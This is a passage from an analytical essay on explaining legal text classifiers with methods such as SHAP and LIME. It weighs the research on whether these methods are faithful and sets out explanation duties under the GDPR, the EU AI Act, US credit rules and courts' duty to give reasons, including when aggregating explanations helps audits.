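If an explanation highlights passages that a lawyer considers irrelevant, it may be misrepresenting the classifier, and a better explanation method would help. But the explanation may also be accurate, because the classifier's output may not depend on the facts that matter legally. A better method would then only expose the problem more clearly, and the classifier itself would have to change.

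Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, favour the second reading. They trained LEGAL-BERT to predict whether each article of the Convention had been violated, invoked without success, or not invoked. They then compared the paragraphs that explanation methods ranked highest with the paragraphs of the facts that the court cited in its ruling. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094, and random scores reached 0.045.

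These numbers are for integrated gradients and contrastive explanations, not LIME or SHAP. Contrastive explanations look for what separates the predicted category from a chosen alternative. Still, the contrast with the Indian appeals is striking. SHAP's AUROC of 0.74 becomes 0.48 when rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Strasbourg classifier was given only the facts, which may explain part of the gap. The standard for comparison was also rough, since a court may refer to a fact as background or rely on one without citing its paragraph. In earlier research that Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite, even experts often disagreed about which facts explained an outcome.

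One child custody case shows how low correlations can arise. The classifier correctly predicted that the applicant's Article 6 claim would fail. The paragraph that the contrastive method ranked first fitted this outcome, because it described how the applicant had not submitted the required documents. The second described how another person had refused to cooperate with supervised meetings, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as favouring the applicant. Both paragraphs were relevant, but a reader could not tell from the ranking why the claim had failed.

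The classifier's mistakes are better evidence about it. It recognised only 87 of the 842 claims that the court had rejected, and labelled most of the others as never having been made. A classifier that applied the legal tests should have recognised more of the rejected claims.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tried to remove legal concepts from the classifier's internal representation of each case, and found no statistically significant loss of performance. They conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The reported accuracies suggest that the two test sets contained only about 22 and 32 cases. The largest fall in F1 was 0.26, apparently from 0.39 to 0.13 for rejected claims, which would be serious if real. For 11 of the 20 concepts in one dataset, the model used to detect the concept scored zero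 on the test cases even before removal. Either the classifier had never represented those concepts, or the detection model had too few examples to find them.

Namazov and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem lies in the classifier, at least for MaRC. The classifier kept much of its confidence when given only MaRC's passages and lost most of it when they were removed, yet the expert usually found them unconvincing. The classifier may therefore be able to reach its answer from text that has little legal meaning. The evidence is not conclusive, because a method that searches for text to keep the score high may find fragments that produce a high score on their own but played little part in the original prediction. LIME's passages did little better than random ones on the normalised measures, so a lawyer's objection to them would reveal even less about the classifier.

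A direct test would remove the expert's passages from a case, then the explanation's passages, then random passages, with the same number of tokens each time. The results would have different implications:

| Result | More likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The score falls most without the explanation's passages | The classifier relies on text that the expert considers unimportant |
| The score falls most without the expert's passages | The explanation missed text that the classifier relies on |
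| Neither set matters more than random passages | The test cannot decide, perhaps because the case repeats the important facts |

The first expert's passages from the ten Strasbourg cases would suit this test. However, the test would have the same weakness as all masking tests, because the classifier would be reading damaged text.

Changing a legally important fact avoids that weakness. Article 6 requires a hearing within a reasonable time, so in a case about delay, a researcher could change the length of the proceedings from nine years to nine months. If the predicted probability of a violation stays the same, the classifier is not using the length of the proceedings, even if an explanation highlights it. If the probability drops sharply but the explanation gives the dates no weight, the explanation is wrong. A lawyer would have to choose the facts and check that the rewritten case is still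 coherent.

Researchers can also check an explanation method on a classifier whose reasons they already know. They could use a linear classifier like the one in the German tenancy-law study, or train a classifier on invented cases in which a known rule decides every outcome and then confirm on new cases that it has learned the rule. They should keep the explanation settings the same across classifiers, as Kilic and colleagues did when comparing their two versions of LEGAL-BERT. If the method reliably finds the known rule, a mismatch on a real classifier of the same design is more likely to come from the classifier than from the method.

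## What the law asks of an explanation, and when aggregation helps

Whether an explanation satisfies a statute depends on who is entitled to it and what they need it for, so legal experts' opinion of the explanation doesn't settle the question. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to understand one decision and perhaps contest it. A regulator, or a court buying software, needs to know how the classifier behaves in general. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in European law, arguing that a person affected by a decision needs at least a local explanation, while a global one may be desirable where the law is concerned with the whole model.

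### Data protection law and a refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is lawful because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

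A decision can fall under these rules even if a person signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a text classifier that scores tenants' letters asking for rent relief, if staff nearly always follow the score.

Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Fresz and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it does, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description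 of every step would not be enough, because the customer could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

A list of weighted words could be part of such an explanation, but it leaves out the procedure, such as the threshold for refusal, and doesn't show what the result would have been with different data. An attribution can be much smaller than the effect of deleting the word, as with "may" in the lease clause, and even deletion is a poor substitute for different data. If a tenant writes "I lost my job in March", the useful comparison is with a letter from a tenant who kept the job, rather than the same letter with "lost" missing. To make that comparison, it is better to rewrite the fact and run the classifier again than to choose between SHAP and LIME.

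The phrase "actually applied" also implies that a plausible but unfaithful explanation would not meet the duty, however well the customer understood it. A company therefore needs evidence that the words it lists affected the particular decision. Naming the method it used cannot satisfy the court, because neither SHAP nor LIME is reliably more faithful on text.

Fresz and colleagues argue that a person should receive feature attributions as well as the court's suggested statement of what would have changed the outcome, because that statement alone gives only a limited account of the decision. They rely partly on the opinion in *SCHUFA*, where the Advocate General called for the reasons for the particular result as well as the factors considered and their weight "on an aggregate level". The opinion is not binding on the court and came before the 2025 ruling, but it is direct legal support for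 giving an individual some aggregated information alongside the reasons for their own case.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. LIME and SHAP help because they describe the classifier's behaviour without disclosing its code. But Fresz and colleagues warn of reverse engineering, and of attacks that use confidence scores to work out whose data the model was trained on. They suggest limiting how many explanations one user can request.

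The GDPR may change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), prepared for an April meeting, is part of a proposed package of amendments to EU digital law, including the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act, and whether it applies yet

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including some in employment, credit, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 86*, the consolidated text of the provision as of 27 July 2026, gives people affected by such systems a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

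Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it covers decisions an official makes after reading a classifier's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence when both might apply.

The word weights from SHAP and LIME cannot explain the system's role in a decision. For that, a deployer would have to describe who saw the classifier's score, whether that person could depart from it and how often they did. The weights might help explain the main elements of the decision if the official relied heavily on the score, but they cannot show the effect of any other documents the official considered that the classifier never read. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European federation of consumer groups, argues that explanations under Article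 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A list of words that doesn't indicate which fact to dispute would usually fail that standard.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates for systems listed in Annex III are now as follows:

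| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (explanations) and Article 74 (inspection) | 2 August 2026 | Applicable, but with little to apply to |
| Article 6(2) and Annex III (high-risk classification) | 2 December 2027 | Not yet applicable |
| Article 13 (transparency to deployers) | 2 December 2027 | Not yet applicable |
| Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 | Not yet applicable |

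On the better reading of Article 86, people affected by a legal classifier in December 2026 must still rely on the GDPR. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) supports this reading. If a high-risk system is already in service when the high-risk rules start, the Act covers its operators only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. This makes it hard to argue that lawmakers left Article 86 out of the postponement on purpose, and that "listed in Annex III" is enough to identify the systems it covers.

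The exemption for existing systems is broad because the European Union's regulation applies it to a type and model rather than to each copy. A company could therefore start using an unchanged classifier in 2029 without new obligations if the vendor had put the first copy on the market before December 2027.

### Loan refusals in the United States

American credit law comes closest to accepting a short ranked list of factors as an explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, given in an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Its official commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

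The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons under a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. If the points simply add up, a factor's shortfall is

shortfall(i) = w(i) · [average(i) − x(i)]

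where x(i) is the applicant's value for factor i, average(i) is the comparison group's average and w(i) is the number of points per unit. This is the factor's SHAP value with the sign reversed, if SHAP uses the same group as its background data.

Suppose a lender gives five points for each year in a job and one point for each $1,000 of income. One applicant has two years in a job and earns $30,000. The average across all applicants is six years and $45,000, while the average for those near the pass mark is four years and $42,000.

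| Factor | Points lost against all applicants | Points lost against applicants near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 20 | 10 |
| Income | 15 | 12 |

Time in the job is the main reason in one comparison and income in the other, and both are acceptable under the commentary. SHAP therefore suits this duty, as long as the lender chooses the background group openly and uses it consistently. LIME's standard version for text has no comparison group, so its coefficients don't correspond to either column.

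Few lenders score free text in this way, but those that do must still give the actual reasons for a refusal in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. If a full stop or the word "the" were a main cause of a refusal, the lender could not replace it with a more sensible word from lower down the list.

### A court's duty to give reasons

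A judgment has to justify its result, which is different from describing how someone reached it. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) draws this distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons. Resck and colleagues likewise see a possible distinction between a "legal explanation" and a "model explanation". An attribution belongs with motivating reasons and model explanations. It may show that "not" raised a prohibition score by 0.45, but it doesn't explain why the tenant should be bound.

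Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to give reasons for their judgments, but not to answer every argument in detail. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), the Strasbourg court found a violation because a Spanish court had ignored a litigant's argument that the claim against him was out of time. Showing that a classifier gave the relevant dates a large weight would not answer that argument. The judge would have to state the time limit, decide when it began and explain whether the claimant had met it.

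SHAP and LIME both produce lists of weighted words, and no such list can meet this duty. If a judge relied on a classifier's draft, however, a party might use an attribution to show that the draft depended on an irrelevant passage, and then ask whether the judge had considered the point independently.

### What users and inspectors need

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61 gives bias, errors and opacity as the reasons for including these systems. The European Commission considers a system that drafts decisions in small-claims cases, for example, too close to the decision to qualify for an exception.

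A law firm that classifies clauses for its own clients falls outside this entry because it is neither a judicial authority nor acting for one. Some court classifiers may also be exempt under Article 6(3), which excludes systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Act's recitals mention sorting incoming documents into categories, so a tool that sends appeals to the right department might qualify, while one that shows a judge which legal test an appeal fails probably would not. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues argue that showing a system is not high-risk requires enough technical explainability to assess its risks.

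*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The accompanying *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and its strengths and limitations. Weighted words can help deployers interpret a single output, but they are much less useful for understanding limitations. For that, deployers also need error rates, the kinds of text that cause mistakes, and a warning if the classifier discards the middle of long documents.

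The Act does not prescribe SHAP, LIME or a minimum level of faithfulness. Harmonised standards were supposed to supply technical detail, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues propose five technical criteria that a deployer could use in the meantime. An explanation should be simple enough for its reader, match the model, work on new data, stay similar for similar inputs and be equally faithful for different groups of people. They measure how well an explanation matches the model, or its fidelity, as the share of cases where the two give the same answer.

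This criterion can favour LIME. If a score of at least 0.50 counts as a prohibition, the equal-weight LIME surrogate matches the lease classifier's label for all eight versions of the clause. A surrogate built from the SHAP values matches it for only six, because it scores the version with "not" alone at 0.55 and "not" with "sublet" at 0.65, whereas the classifier scores both at 0.30. Yet only SHAP's values account exactly for the score of the full sentence. Before writing a fidelity target into a contract, a deployer should therefore decide whether it wants to predict the classifier's labels or divide up one score.

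People who rely on a classifier may also have duties that predate the AI Act. In its 2011 *ISION* judgment, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that company directors who lack expertise may rely on outside advice only if they choose an independent and qualified expert, provide all the relevant information and carefully check that the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues report a consensus among legal scholars that these conditions should also apply to machine learning.

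Suppose a director uses a classifier to check a company's 2,000 leases, and it labels none as prohibiting subletting. Some scholars would let the director check this result against experience and market knowledge. Fresz and colleagues disagree, because the director has to check the advice itself for false assumptions, gaps and contradictions. They regard feature attributions from methods such as SHAP as the simplest aid, and recommend using several methods because none guarantees a correct explanation. They also want a confidence estimate for the explanation and a permanent record of it.

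The argument for a record and an error margin is convincing. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than they imply, although they acknowledge that it guarantees nothing. SHAP and LIME both rely on masked text and can make the same mistake. A director would learn more from reading a random sample of the leases, including some that contain the word "sublet".

Inspectors have stronger powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data they need, which can include remote access through a programming interface. Authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For systems used in the administration of justice, the inspector must be a data protection authority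 or a body appointed under similar conditions, and inspections must not interfere with judicial independence.

An inspector who can query the classifier doesn't have to rely on a vendor's list of words. The inspector can run SHAP and LIME with the same number of queries, compare both with a random ranking, and then change legally relevant facts in the input text to see how the output changes. This would avoid the main weakness of the Amazon audit, in which researchers had to explain stand-in models.

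### Arguments for combining explanations, and their limits

Single explanations are noisy, and averaging many of them reduces the noise. The argument that averaging helps in legal use is an inference from experiments such as Mor and colleagues' work on aggregation. Fresz and colleagues supply the reason it would matter, which is that inconsistent explanations confuse people who cannot resolve the differences. The objection is also an inference from the technical evidence. Averaging preserves any error that all the explanations share, such as LIME's negative weight for "sublet" under its default sampling. Averaging across different tenants' letters is also unnecessary for reducing noise in the explanation of one letter, because running the method 20 times on that letter reduces the noise and keeps the explanation about that tenant.

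Equal treatment is a better argument for aggregating explanations, because nobody can tell from a single case whether an authority treats like cases alike. This argument is an inference from Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of consistency, which compares predictions that have the same explanation. Suppose "arrears" and "illness" are the top two words in the explanations for 60 rent relief requests, of which the classifier favours 45 and rejects 15. An auditor should read the 15 rejected requests. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a missed deadline, or the classifier may be responding to something irrelevant.

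A global ranking of words would not reveal this problem, since it would list "arrears" and "illness" near the top whether the classifier rejected 15 of the letters or none. The auditor has to group the local explanations and keep each one linked to its decision. The grouped result still doesn't replace an individual explanation. The GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, entitles each of the 15 tenants to learn how the procedure applied to their own data, and Fresz and colleagues conclude that this requires local explanations.

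Reviewers can also search a combined list for words that should not matter. Waltl and colleagues argued this for German tenancy law, where words about wear and tear suggested that their classifier had overfitted. The same search could find a judge's name, a law firm's email footer or a word for someone's religion. Extending the argument to protected characteristics is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a high rank for such a word gives a reviewer something specific to investigate.

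The absence of protected words from an explanation proves much less. Suppose a classifier ignores "he" and "she" but lowers a claim's score by 0.20 if it mentions childcare. If 30% of women's claims and 5% of men's mention it, women's claims will score 0.05 lower on average, even though every gendered word has an attribution of zero. Conversely, a high weight for "religion" may be proper in a refugee claim based on religious persecution. The Strasbourg study by El Kacemi and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because explanation scores and fairness measures did not change together.

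The explanations may also be more faithful for some groups than for others. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call equal faithfulness across groups "homogeneity". If fidelity is 0.95 for men's claims and 0.80 for women's, and men bring two thirds of the claims, the overall figure is a reassuring 0.90. Measuring either kind of gap requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the European Union's 2026 regulation, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data to detect bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions.

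Lawyers may find it more natural to compare the top words with legal doctrine, as Waltl and colleagues did. However, a word's legal force depends on its context. For example, "nicht" counted against a prohibition. Legal force also depends on whether the tenant's or the landlord's position is at issue. A list for legal review should therefore be specific to a category and a party, use phrases such as "may not" where possible, and link each entry to several clauses.

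An explanation that matches legal doctrine may also be falsely reassuring, because the explanation method may have favoured familiar words. Fresz and colleagues therefore treat an explanation's coherence with prior knowledge separately from its correctness.

The argument with the clearest legal basis is that duties about a whole system require evidence about the whole system. Fresz and colleagues make this argument for product safety. It extends to Article 13 because one prediction is not enough to learn a classifier's strengths and limitations. A combined ranking based on a representative sample could be part of that evidence.

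But averages hide rare cases, and those may be the ones that concern a regulator most. In the LexGLUE training data, about 45 of the 9,000 Strasbourg cases involve freedom of religion. If a word has an average absolute SHAP value of 0.20 in those cases and zero elsewhere, its average over the full collection is 0.001, so it would rank below a word with a trivial value of 0.005 in every case. This objection is an inference from the arithmetic, and separate word lists for each article largely resolve it. A person would still need to read the cases in very small categories, because 45 cases are too few to rank hundreds of words reliably.

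A more basic objection is that any explanation includes only some of the information about a model. Fresz and colleagues cite Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who argue that only disclosure of the model itself permits proper scrutiny. That standard is too strict for lawyers checking clause types, but the objection is serious for courts. A combined ranking should help an inspector decide what to test, but it should not become a reason to refuse access under Article 74.

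### Four legal uses compared

The value of aggregation depends on how short the texts are, how well a lawyer can check the categories and whether anyone is entitled to reasons for a single result.

| Use | Main question for the law | Role of a local explanation | Role of aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause typing | Can the lawyer or client rely on the result? | Checking a disputed clause | Strong: finding bad patterns for each clause type |
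| Document disclosure | Was the search reasonable? | Pointing a reviewer to a passage | Moderate: finding irrelevant signals |
| Outcome prediction | Who uses the forecast, and for what? | Weak as a legal reason | Moderate: finding shortcuts for each legal issue |
| Decisions affecting individuals | Can the person understand and contest the decision? | Useful with reasons and a test of changed facts | For auditors, with only a supporting role for the person |

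Clause typing is the best case for aggregation. The sentences are often short enough to compute SHAP values exactly or nearly exactly, and a lawyer can recognise "may not" or "is forbidden to" as a sensible signal. LIME is adequate for finding such patterns if repeated runs agree. SHAP is better for adding up contributions over many clauses because its signed values have a common unit. A reviewer should make separate lists for clauses the classifier got wrong and test the top phrases by rewriting them.

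For document disclosure in the United States, Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the lawyer who signs a response to make a reasonable inquiry first. The important evidence is how many responsive documents the search missed, which no ranking of words can estimate. A random sample can. Suppose a party produces 34,000 responsive documents and rejects 600,000 others. If 15 of 1,500 randomly chosen rejected documents turn out to be responsive, the search probably missed about 6,000 and found 85% of the total.

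A ranking that combines word scores across documents could still show that the classifier relied on an email footer instead of the subject of the request. For individual documents, the passages that Chhatwal and colleagues use as explanations are more practical than word scores. When a party withholds a document as privileged, Rule 26(b)(5) requires a description that lets the other side assess the claim, which neither SHAP nor LIME can supply.

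A classifier that predicts case outcomes can raise very different legal questions depending on who uses it. A law firm that uses it to decide whether to settle owes its client competent advice, but the AI Act's Annex III entry for the courts does not cover the firm. A judge who uses it to apply the law would bring it within that entry once the rules take effect. In either case, a lawyer should not present the top words as legal reasons, because experts often reject passages extracted from Strasbourg cases.

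Aggregation is more useful here for finding shortcuts. If country names rank highly in a Strasbourg classifier, the classifier may be predicting violations from a state's past record instead of the facts of the case. Researchers could check by changing the country name and any other details that identify the country, while keeping the rest of the case the same. They should do this separately for each Convention article, since a shortcut for Article 6 may not work for Article 9.

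Decisions affecting individuals require the most care. An agency that refuses rent relief should tell the tenant the legal ground for the refusal, the facts it relied on, what the classifier contributed, and which changes in those facts would have altered the result. SHAP or LIME can help staff find facts to test, but staff should confirm the effect by running the classifier on a corrected version of the tenant's letter. The auditor should receive aggregated explanations together with error rates and outcomes for each group. Knowing which factors usually matter may help the tenant, but the tenant most needs to know whether the agency misread the letter.
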